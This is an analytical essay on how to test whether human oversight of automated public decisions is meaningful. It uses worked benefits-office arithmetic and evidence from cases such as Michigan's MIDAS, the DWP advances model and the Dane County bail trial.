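# When is human oversight of automated decisions meaningful? Separate tests for correcting errors, accountability and dignity

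## Why the purpose of oversight decides how to test it

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of having a person check what a computer system decides, or proposes to decide, about someone, such as whether a benefit continues, who gets a loan or an interview, or whom a weapon strikes. Legislators often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a survey by Ben Green that found more than forty government policies with such a requirement. Regulators also tend to qualify the requirement. The UK Information Commissioner's Office insists that human input be "meaningful", as *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the practice, points out, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. The rules seldom state what the person is there to achieve, and without that nobody can say what would count as success.

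An automated decision, in the sense that matters for this question, is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that it recommends and a person then approves. The definition is wide on purpose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the reason in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect an automated one, whoever signs at the end. Psychologists call this tendency, to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, automation bias. The EDPS stops short of calling every recommendation system automated, but it advises organisations to presume automation wherever staff lean heavily on the recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects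 by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. (Frequent agreement does not prove bias, of course. Officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right.)

Officials sometimes define automated decisions more narrowly. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit, for risk of fraud. An employee decides every request that the model rates as high risk, so the department's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that there is "no automated decision making". The same record mentions other requests that are "approved automatically". A person therefore makes any decision to refuse an advance, but some advances are approved without one. It is also arguable whether the model "recommends" anything, since the employee sees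 no risk rating and does not know that the model sent the case.

### Gates and switches

A reviewer is the person whose job is to check, approve or overturn the system's output in individual cases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions that such a person can hold. A gate is a person without whose act no decision issues. A switch is a person who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. (The older terms are "in the loop" and "on the loop", which people use loosely enough to cover almost anything.)

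We can tell a gate from a switch by imagining the process without the person. If it would then produce no decisions, the person was a gate. If it would still produce decisions, but the person could have prevented or changed one of them, the person was a switch. Baum and Laux apply this test to a well-known scale of levels of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. These levels differ in kind causally, because if the human does not respond, the decision is blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six. The scale presents the change as just one more step towards machine authority.

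A person's position can differ from one decision to another. If a car needs the driver's approval to change lanes but picks its own route, the driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. The position also depends on timing. A supervisor who reviews a batch before its release can still stop any decision in it, but one who reads last week's logs, after the decisions have taken effect, can only change how the system treats later cases.

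Neither position shows that the oversight is meaningful. A mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", in Baum and Laux's phrase, so a clerk who approves every case without considering whether it is right (rubber-stamping) still satisfies the definition. They argue that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. The person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. A switch with all three may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

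Baum and Laux also reserve the word "oversight" for switches because, they argue, a gate is part of the process and an overseer should stand outside it. They allow that one person may hold both roles, with some loss of critical distance. Their proposal is about terminology, and the distinction between gate and switch is useful without it. Many of the people whom lawmakers and employers call overseers are gates, and it is fair to ask whether their work has any value.

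Experience in welfare administration gives some reason for doubt. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Crootof and colleagues report that when a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were still wrong. The reviewers may have helped a good deal, but we can't tell from these two figures because reviewers may have handled a different mix of cases. Still, having a reviewer in place did not prevent a high rate of false accusations.

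*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) studies staff in Polish employment offices who worked with an algorithm that profiled jobseekers. According to a seminar announcement from ITA, a technology-assessment institute in Vienna, the study provides evidence that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm's advice. Sztandar-Sztanderska traces the limits on their oversight to policy, organisation, professional role and technology, most of which would not appear in a diagram of who approves what.

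### What the person is for

Specialists' definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight are sensible, but they all assume roughly the same purpose, which is better outcomes. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a safety layer and calls it effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harms. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone prepared and placed to reduce risks substantially. Accountability appears in the EDPS's account only as one of several qualities that effective oversight should enhance. Yet a reviewer whose job is to give a claimant honest reasons, or to make sure that somebody has read the claimant's side, could do that job well without changing any outcome.

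The phrase "meaningful human control" is prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic observes that people who call for such control usually discuss who should exert it and when, but rarely ask why. Human control can serve quite different purposes, and an arrangement that serves one may be useless for another. Calls that don't specify a purpose therefore produce descriptions too general to help anyone design an institution. Davidovic proposes naming the purpose first, then using it to decide at what stage of the system's life the person should be involved, what institution should surround that person, and what kind of explanation the person needs. She identifies five common purposes.

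| Purpose | Where control belongs | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever testing shows that it works best, generally at deployment | The common ways the system fails, so that users know when not to trust it |
| Responsibility and accountability | Flexible; even an arbitrary assignment can serve if it is clear | Enough for the responsible person to form a justified belief |
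| Morality and dignity | On most accounts, at the final link before the harm | None specified |
| Democratic engagement and consent | At least partly with the people whom the decisions affect | Enough to consent, dissent or challenge a particular result |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the appearance of control builds trust, for example a backup driver | None specified |

The purpose of oversight determines what arrangement is needed, and the contrast between legal responsibility and dignity shows this best. A strict-liability rule could make a system's owner answer for its malfunctions. The owner would then be legally "in control", even if nobody looked at any of the system's outputs. That would not satisfy someone who holds that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, because most versions of that view require a human being to be the proximate cause of the death.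 For safety, Davidovic would use empirical analysis alone to decide what place a person should have, which seems to imply that safety gives no reason to include a person who only adds mistakes.

Her claim about explanations is less well supported. She explains what the person needs to know for safety, responsibility and democratic engagement, but not for the other two purposes, and it is not obvious that a backup driver who is there to reassure people needs any explanation. Her claim about location and institution does not depend on the one about explanations.

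Davidovic also separates accountability from responsibility. She suggests that accountability sometimes requires only knowing why the decision was A rather than B, which a software tool that estimates which inputs drove an output might supply. Responsibility requires a human, because we cannot currently hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense. In a fuller sense than hers, accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and no software tool can owe such a duty. Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fair target of blame or praise for the outcome.

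Davidovic acknowledges that a single call for control can have more than one purpose, and she advises being explicit about the main ones. She later argued in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) that workable policy on military AI needs a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she is a senior researcher, such a taxonomy would cover the purposes, types and targets of human involvement, with "targets" meaning what exactly a policy governs.

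Crootof and colleagues, who are legal scholars, reached a similar conclusion from the regulator's side. They list nine roles that a policymaker might want a human to play, and they offer the list as illustrative rather than complete:

- **Corrective:** fix factual errors, adjust for unusual circumstances, counter bias.
- **Resilience:** take over or shut the system down when it fails.
- **Justificatory:** give reasons for the decision.
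- **Dignitary:** protect the dignity of the people it affects.
- **Accountability:** bear liability or censure.
- **Stand-in:** show that somebody has done something about the risk.
- **Friction:** slow the process down.
- **Warm body:** preserve a human job.
- **Interface:** help people deal with the system.

The roles call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies the decision must understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need to be able to change it. If the organisation only wants someone to take the blame, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge", that person may not need any power. They also warn that one role can be presented as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a strong reason to say that they correct errors, and a legislator who accepts this may overlook the option of requiring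 a more accurate system.

Error correction, accountability and dignity deserve the closest attention. Each appears on both lists, and each depends on what the reviewer does with the individual case, which most of the other purposes do not. A reviewer can fill the warm-body role just by being present, and the friction role just by slowing the process down. Institutional stability can rest on appearances. Consent comes from the people affected rather than the reviewer, and resilience concerns the breakdown of a whole system more than the merits of one decision. The three purposes are also close to the problems that the philosopher Linda Eggert raises with the popular notion of meaningful human control, which *Humanwashing* lists as compliance, dignity and responsibility. Crootof and colleagues treat reason-giving as a separate role, but it fits under accountability in the fuller sense, since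 an accountable person is expected to give reasons.

### The form of a test

Davidovic's argument suggests that any oversight arrangement is meaningful for a given purpose when it meets the conditions that achieving that purpose depends on. A purpose-specific test is the set of those conditions for one stated purpose. To apply it, an assessor names the purpose, identifies the conditions, and checks the arrangement against each one. The same arrangement can therefore be meaningful for one purpose and not for another. For example, a reviewer who understands the system's reasoning but cannot alter its result may be well placed to justify decisions but has no means of correcting them.

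Legal standards often list requirements, and a requirement can relate to a purpose of oversight in three ways that are easy to confuse. A requirement is *necessary* if nobody can achieve the purpose without it. For example, nobody can correct an error without some power to change the result. A set of requirements is *sufficient* if meeting all of them guarantees that the purpose is achieved. Power to change the result is not sufficient for correcting errors, because the reviewer may never notice one. Meeting a requirement is *evidence* that the purpose is achieved if it gives us more reason to think so, though evidence can mislead. A training certificate is evidence that a reviewer is competent, but it does not make the reviewer competent, and an untrained reviewer may be competent too.

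The British benefits model shows how easily a refused payment can be mistaken for a correct decision. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct when the employee who receives it then refuses payment. An employee who wrongly refused an honest claimant would therefore make the model look more accurate. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years staff refused around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged as high risk. That figure does not show how many of the refusals were correct.

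The department has taken precautions that improve its evidence. It hides the risk score from staff and mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests, so an employee cannot simply defer to the model. The figures also provide some evidence that staff checked requests independently. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests as the younger group's. To learn whether the refusals were correct, someone would have to establish the truth about the claims by other means.

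### A benefits office

A simpler, invented office allows the tests to be compared on the same facts. Each month, its computer system flags 1,000 benefit claims for stopping payment, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. The number of wrong flags is assumed here, but a real office would have to find it out.

A payment stops only if one caseworker approves the stop. The caseworker has about nine minutes for each case, which adds up to 150 hours a month. Unlike the staff at DWP, this caseworker sees the system's score for the claim, along with the claimant's file. Claimants may send a statement.

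## Catching errors: measuring whether the reviewer improves outcomes

A reviewer who is there to catch errors succeeds if fewer decisions are wrong with the reviewer than without. This difference is the reviewer's counterfactual impact, and to measure it we have to decide what would happen without the reviewer. In the benefits office, a flag stops a payment only if the caseworker approves, so if we just removed the caseworker, no payments would stop. A more useful comparison is with an office where every flag stops a payment automatically.

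Three quantities then determine the result. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns. The false override rate, f, is the share of the right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, some wrong outputs still get through, a share e(1 − d) of all cases, and the reviewer spoils some right ones, a share (1 − e)f. Review therefore lowers the error rate by

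e·d − (1 − e)·f

This is positive only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. The formula is for cases with only two possible decisions, where overturning a wrong one always produces a right one. It leaves out mistakes about claims the system never flagged, which the caseworker never sees.

In the benefits office, e is 10 percent, so the caseworker has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one. Equivalently, more than half of the caseworker's overrides must be right, because each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds one.

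Suppose a caseworker overturns 60 of the month's 1,000 flags, 40 of them wrong and 20 right. Then d is 40 percent, f is about 2.2 percent, and d/f is 18. Errors fall from 100 to 80. A second caseworker has the same override rate of 6 percent but picks the 60 flags at random. On average, 6 of those will be wrong and 54 right, so errors rise from 100 to 148.

### Two kinds of mistake

Few people would regard a reviewer's two kinds of mistake as equally bad, though the discussion so far has counted them equally. Leaving a wrong flag in place stops a payment to someone who is entitled to it, while overturning a correct flag continues a payment to someone who is not. A false accusation can also cost the accused person far more than the benefit in dispute. Michigan's unemployment agency used the MIDAS system to find fraud, and in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* the U.S. District Court for the Eastern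 District of Michigan describes one claimant who received a demand for $34,475, of which only $7,095 was benefits and the rest was a penalty.

Let k be the number of times worse a wrongful stop is than a wrongful payment. Review then reduces total harm if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/(k·e). If k is 3, the ratio that the caseworker must exceed drops from 9 to 3. If k is above 9, even a caseworker who overturns flags at random reduces harm. In that case, the office should not be stopping payments on these flags at all, because the harm from one wrongful stop in ten would outweigh the benefit of the nine correct ones.

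Two reviewers can also leave the same number of errors but of different kinds. The first caseworker leaves 80 errors, of which 60 are wrongful stops and 20 are wrongful payments. A more cautious colleague who overturns 30 wrong flags and 10 right ones also leaves 80, but 70 are wrongful stops and 10 are wrongful payments. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people distinguish a signal from noise, measures that ability separately from how much evidence a person demands before acting. On that model, the two caseworkers have almost exactly the same ability, but the colleague demands more evidence before overturning a flag. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of overall performance can miss such differences, and that a recommendation from an AI system can shift how much evidence people require.

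In the usual account, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, how much evidence a reviewer should demand depends on how common the signal is, how well the reviewer can detect it, and the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that reviewers respond to the drawbacks they perceive, including those of intervening. A consultant to Michigan's agency recommended sending a case to a manager for approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the system. Such a rule would give examiners a reason to demand more evidence before disagreeing, and that reason is unrelated to how much a mistake would harm the claimant.

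### When the system improves

Now suppose a new version of the system gets only 1 percent of its flags wrong, and the first caseworker's d and f stay the same. The caseworker overturns 4 of the 10 wrong flags and 22 of the 990 right ones, so the month ends with about 28 errors instead of the 10 there would have been without review. The caseworker is as good as ever at telling wrong flags from right ones, but the required ratio has risen to 99 and theirs is still 18. With a ratio of 18, review starts to add errors once e falls below about 5.3 percent.

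| Caseworker and share of flags wrong | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Errors without and with review | Share of stops that are wrong, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker, 10% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 100 → 80 | 10% → 6.4% |
| Random overrides, 10% | 6 of 100 | 54 of 900 | 100 → 148 | 10% → 10% |
| First caseworker, 1% | 4 of 10 | 22 of 990 | 10 → 28 | 1% → 0.6% |

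Reviewing a more accurate system does harm when the caseworker keeps overriding it as if it had not improved. A caseworker who knew about the improvement could demand stronger evidence before overriding, and one who never overrides does no damage. Even 4 corrections outweigh 22 spoiled decisions if a wrongful stop is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. But the improvement leaves fewer errors for review to catch. Even perfect review would now remove only 10 errors a month for 150 hours of work, and the office might save more claimants from mistakes by using those hours elsewhere.

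We also have to check which error rate has fallen. The e in the formula is the share of *reviewed* outputs that are wrong, and a system can be very accurate overall while most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims should be stopped. A system that correctly flags 900 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others gets almost 99 percent of all claims right. But it also produces 990 wrong flags, which is 52 percent of all flags, so a reviewer checking them would have many errors to correct. A supplier's claim of 99 percent accuracy is therefore not enough for the office to decide whether to keep its caseworker.

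### Overrides, appeals and the Michigan figures

Override rates are popular because they are easy to count. Someone who overturns five decisions can have corrected at most five errors, but beyond setting that limit, the rate is of very little use for judging quality, as the example of the two caseworkers with 60 overrides each shows. Research on courts supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on judges and algorithms, reports several studies in which judges frequently overrode recommendations, and describes a study of 62 judges in which only some did better than the algorithm.

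Appeals are an incomplete guide to errors, even though someone outside the original process decides them. A claimant whose payment wrongly continues has no reason to appeal, so appeals give no information about f. They also miss many wrongful stops. The public broadcaster WKAR (2017) reported that Michigan's agency re-examined more than 62,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent. According to the District Court, errors in the notices meant that many claimants learned of a finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

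The cases that reach an appeal are also unrepresentative, and an error rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. In 2015 the agency pulled back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge, and its staff upheld the fraud finding in only 8 percent of the first 7,328 they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

In the best-known comparison from Michigan, 93 percent of fraud findings were wrong when MIDAS acted alone, against 44 percent when a person was involved. The 93 percent comes from a partial review by the agency itself, not from an audit. The state Auditor General's audit of MIDAS came out in February 2016 (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016), and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93 percent that December as the result of a new review. According to Michigan Building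 Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state had examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The Associated Press (2017) compared the two percentages in May 2017, when the agency was only about halfway through the cases that involved staff.

The final figures show a smaller gap between the cases that the computer resolved alone and those that it referred to an investigator. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of 40,195 findings in the first group and 44 percent of 22,589 in the second. Claimants had not appealed any of these findings.

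The remaining 41 points may not reflect the investigators' contribution, because investigators may have handled a different mix of cases and "involvement" did not always mean checking. Staff could apply the computer's "logic trees", which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer a questionnaire. In one case described by the court, an agency witness attributed the findings to an examiner. But the decisive steps appear in the log as "batch", the term for automatic changes, and they took place within seconds of each other, outside office hours.

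Some reversals also had causes other than a failure to check the machine. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published midway through the review, explains the reversals in staff-involved cases. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 percent, the agency had since contacted the claimant and learned something new. An investigator who followed the agency's method could therefore produce a finding that the agency would later call wrong. After finishing the review, the agency said that most reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

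Even with randomly assigned cases and diligent investigators, these percentages could not show whether review reduced errors overall, because they cover only findings of fraud that were still standing. The 22,589 cases exclude claimants whom investigators cleared, rightly or wrongly. The share of stops that are wrong can fall even as total errors rise. In the last row of the table, where 1 percent of flags are wrong, the first caseworker lowers that share from 1 percent to 0.6 percent but nearly triples the total number of errors.

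### Estimating the reviewer's effect

Unlike most places where people study decisions, the benefits office has a record of every flag, so it knows what would have happened to each claim without the caseworker. It doesn't know which decisions were right. To measure the overall effect of review, it needs to find this out only for the decisions the caseworker changed, since the other 940 would have been the same anyway. If the office thoroughly investigated a random sample of overrides and about two-thirds proved right, it could conclude that review was reducing errors. To estimate d and f separately, it would also have to investigate a sample of approved stops.

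One way to investigate the sampled cases is to have another caseworker decide them independently, without seeing the score or the first decision. The second caseworker has more time and, ideally, can telephone the claimant. But both caseworkers can make the same mistake. In Michigan, a second examiner who also averaged wages over the quarter would have confirmed thousands of findings that the agency later reversed. Agreement between reviewers is good evidence only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes.

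Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system whose provider promises to select minority candidates at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent, which falls short of the provider's standard. Whether this difference is unfair is a matter of judgement, so we can't be certain that a reviewer who lets it through has made an error. An office can still calculate d and f against a standard it has chosen, but a poor standard will make the results unreliable.

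Planted test cases avoid much of the uncertainty. The office takes old claims whose correct outcome it has established, gives some of them wrong flags and others right ones, and slips them into the caseworker's pile. The shares of wrong and right flags that the caseworker overturns directly estimate d and f. The office must remove the test cases before they affect anyone's payments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts empirical tests of this general kind with checklists. In the tests, overseers work for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect errors and override accurately. The checklists cover matters such as whether staff have had training or whether a stop button exists. A checklist is cheap, but an office can pass it even if its oversight doesn't work. The tests need expertise and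 money, their results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them.

A test needs many cases, especially to measure f. With d at 40 percent and a tenth of flags wrong, review helps as long as f stays below about 4.4 percent. The first caseworker's f is 2.2 percent. In a batch of 50 right flags, a caseworker at either rate would typically overturn one or two, so the test could not distinguish helpful review from useless review. Several hundred right flags would give a better estimate, but reviewing 500 at nine minutes each would take 75 hours, half of the caseworker's month. The mix of right and wrong flags also matters, because a batch in which half the flags are wrong may make people more suspicious than usual. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues more generally that an experiment's design can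 change how readily judges follow an algorithm.

A third method is to withhold the recommendation at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people after arrest or to require cash bail. A tool scored each person's risk and recommended one or the other, but the judge saw the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 percent when the judge had. Showing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone would have tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released. This is evidence that the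 judge improved on the tool, which the 25 percent override rate alone could not have shown.

The researchers had to overcome the selective labels problem. When a judge requires bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved if released without it. An evaluator who looked only at people released without bail would never see a needless demand for it, and a judge who required bail from everyone would appear to make no mistakes. Benefits offices face the same problem whenever they stop a payment without investigating further.

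Random assignment partly solves this problem. Imagine 1,000 cases in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 620 people who go on to behave well, and with it, 600. The groups are alike apart from chance, so each contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With the recommendation, the judge must therefore have needlessly required bail from about 20 more people. This comparison shows how the recommendation changed the number of needless bail demands, but not the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore measure the difference between the judge with and without the tool, but they can calculate only a range for the tool on its own, because it did not decide alone in either group. They also vary the relative weight of the two mistakes and report at which ratios the evidence favours each arrangement, so that readers can apply their own view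 of k.

Withholding a recommendation tests whether the system helps the person. It doesn't test whether the person improves on the system, but it is still useful to the benefits office because it shows how the caseworker decides without the score. The office would have to mix in some unflagged claims, as DWP does, or the caseworker would know that the system had flagged every claim.

Case-by-case randomisation also assumes that one case does not affect how the reviewer handles the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people adapt to a tool over time. A caseworker who has relied on a score for months may have lost some skill at working without it. Their decisions with the score hidden would then be worse than those of someone who had never used it,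 making the system look more helpful than it is. Reviewers can also develop automation bias, tire of alerts, or gradually learn when the tool is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases: some always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. This separates the effect of first using the tool from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. But the estimates are less precise, and an office with one caseworker can't run such a trial.

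### The reviewer who never intervenes

A reviewer who watches carefully and never has to act is not idle, even though counterfactual impact seems to give them no credit. Baum and Laux point out that if an output had been defective, it "would have been prevented". A reviewer can oversee a system excellently for a month without overriding it if the system makes no mistakes.

The objection is correct about a single month's record, but d describes what the reviewer does when an error occurs, not how many errors occur. If the system made no errors in March, March provides no evidence about d, and the reviewer's value lies in catching errors that may come later, for instance after a faulty software update. An office could reasonably pay for that as a kind of insurance. Its value depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether the reviewer would notice it.

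That last condition needs evidence, since a clerk who approves everything without reading also has a month without overrides. Planted cases can supply that evidence even when real errors are too rare to count. Sometimes the override record can supply it too. If 1 percent of 1,000 flags are wrong, a caseworker who has a 40 percent chance of catching each error independently has only about a 0.6 percent chance of missing all ten. In the original office, with 100 wrong flags every month, a caseworker who never overturns one has let all 100 through, and so cannot claim that bad outputs would have been stopped.

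## Catching errors: what makes a reviewer competent

The correction rate and the false override rate show how well a reviewer does, but they don't explain why one caseworker catches 40 wrong flags in a month and another catches none. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and derives four conditions for effective oversight from it. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power), they know what that action is and when to take it (epistemic access), they can go through with it (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions).

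Competence is not on the list. Sterz and colleagues think that a competent person is more likely to meet the conditions and that an incompetent one will probably fail them. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so that the knowledge someone needs to supervise a factory robot may be far too little for judging university applications. (They argue too that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, which matters more for accountability than for catching errors.)

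### How each condition can fail

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker in the benefits office would have little of it if a manager reversed nearly all of their overrides, even though no payment stops without the caseworker's approval. Overriding would then be a "pseudo-option", a choice that appears to change something but doesn't. The correction rate, d, and the false override rate, f, would both fall close to zero because few overrides, correct or mistaken, would take effect. The office would end up with roughly the errors that the system would make alone.

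Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what an intervention would do. An employer might report someone else's wages under the claimant's name. The system then flags the claim, and the caseworker opens a file that contains the same false record and nothing else about earnings. Nine minutes is not long enough to track down the employer. A caseworker who cannot tell wrong flags from right ones will overturn both at the same rate, which adds errors in this office.

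Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which might be so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay focused. A caseworker with 1,000 similar files a month has much the same problem. Someone who has stopped concentrating will usually approve whatever comes up. This lowers d and tends to lower f, although a tired caseworker may also misread a file and overturn a correct flag.

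Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, here wanting to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A reviewer can lack them without malice. If the office requires a written report for every override and none for an approval, a caseworker who wants to go home on time will approve doubtful flags, and d will fall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for this reason that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. Unsuitable intentions can also raise f, since some people override a system because they resent it or want to feel needed.

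### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not point out. The benefits caseworker sees only flagged claims, so the danger is an error of commission, such as approving a stop that a proper reading of the file would have shown to be wrong.

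Automation bias is worst with systems that are usually right, because checking them seldom turns up an error and it is rational to spend the attention elsewhere. After a long period without bad consequences, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when both had higher-quality AI.

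The opposite fault is unwarranted distrust, or algorithm aversion. People who have seen a system make mistakes may ignore it afterwards, even when it is more accurate than they are, which raises f. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, associate automation bias with tasks that have a knowable answer, such as diagnosis, and aversion with forecasts of what people will do. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the studies it covered that showed automation bias involved forecasts, so it would be unwise to predict a reviewer's fault from the task alone.

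A general change in trust moves both rates in the same direction. In an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical would therefore probably raise both d and f. It does not help them distinguish wrong flags from correct ones, and whether it reduces errors depends on how many flags are wrong.

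### The evidence up to 2024

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Any token involvement can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions, and officials with real discretion tend to use it badly. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the rate at which they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention. (The later trial in Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, is a reminder that frequent overrides can also be good ones.)

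De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an accidental fault in a child welfare screening tool. No ethics committee would have allowed researchers to cause the fault as an experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault later gave the tool some false inputs, so it displayed wrong scores.

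The researchers compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated 66 percent of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those wrongly labelled. They were better at spotting risks that the tool had understated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions also proved sound, since investigation led to services for the family in more than half of these understated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others.

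The gap between 66 and 57 percent is modest, and "wrong" means only that the score differed from what the model should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score could be inaccurate for a particular family. Still, trained staff were making real decisions, and they did not follow the score blindly.

There is much more evidence on whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The differences below are in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average results in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination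 did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

The benefits office already has the system, so it needs to know what the caseworker adds. Comparing oversight with people working alone makes oversight look good but doesn't measure that contribution.

### Newer experiments

The same pattern appears with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results also varied a great deal between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular office will perform.

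*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for public benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers scripted these suggestions to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent. The results therefore concern the caseworkers' behaviour and do not go out of date when a particular model does.

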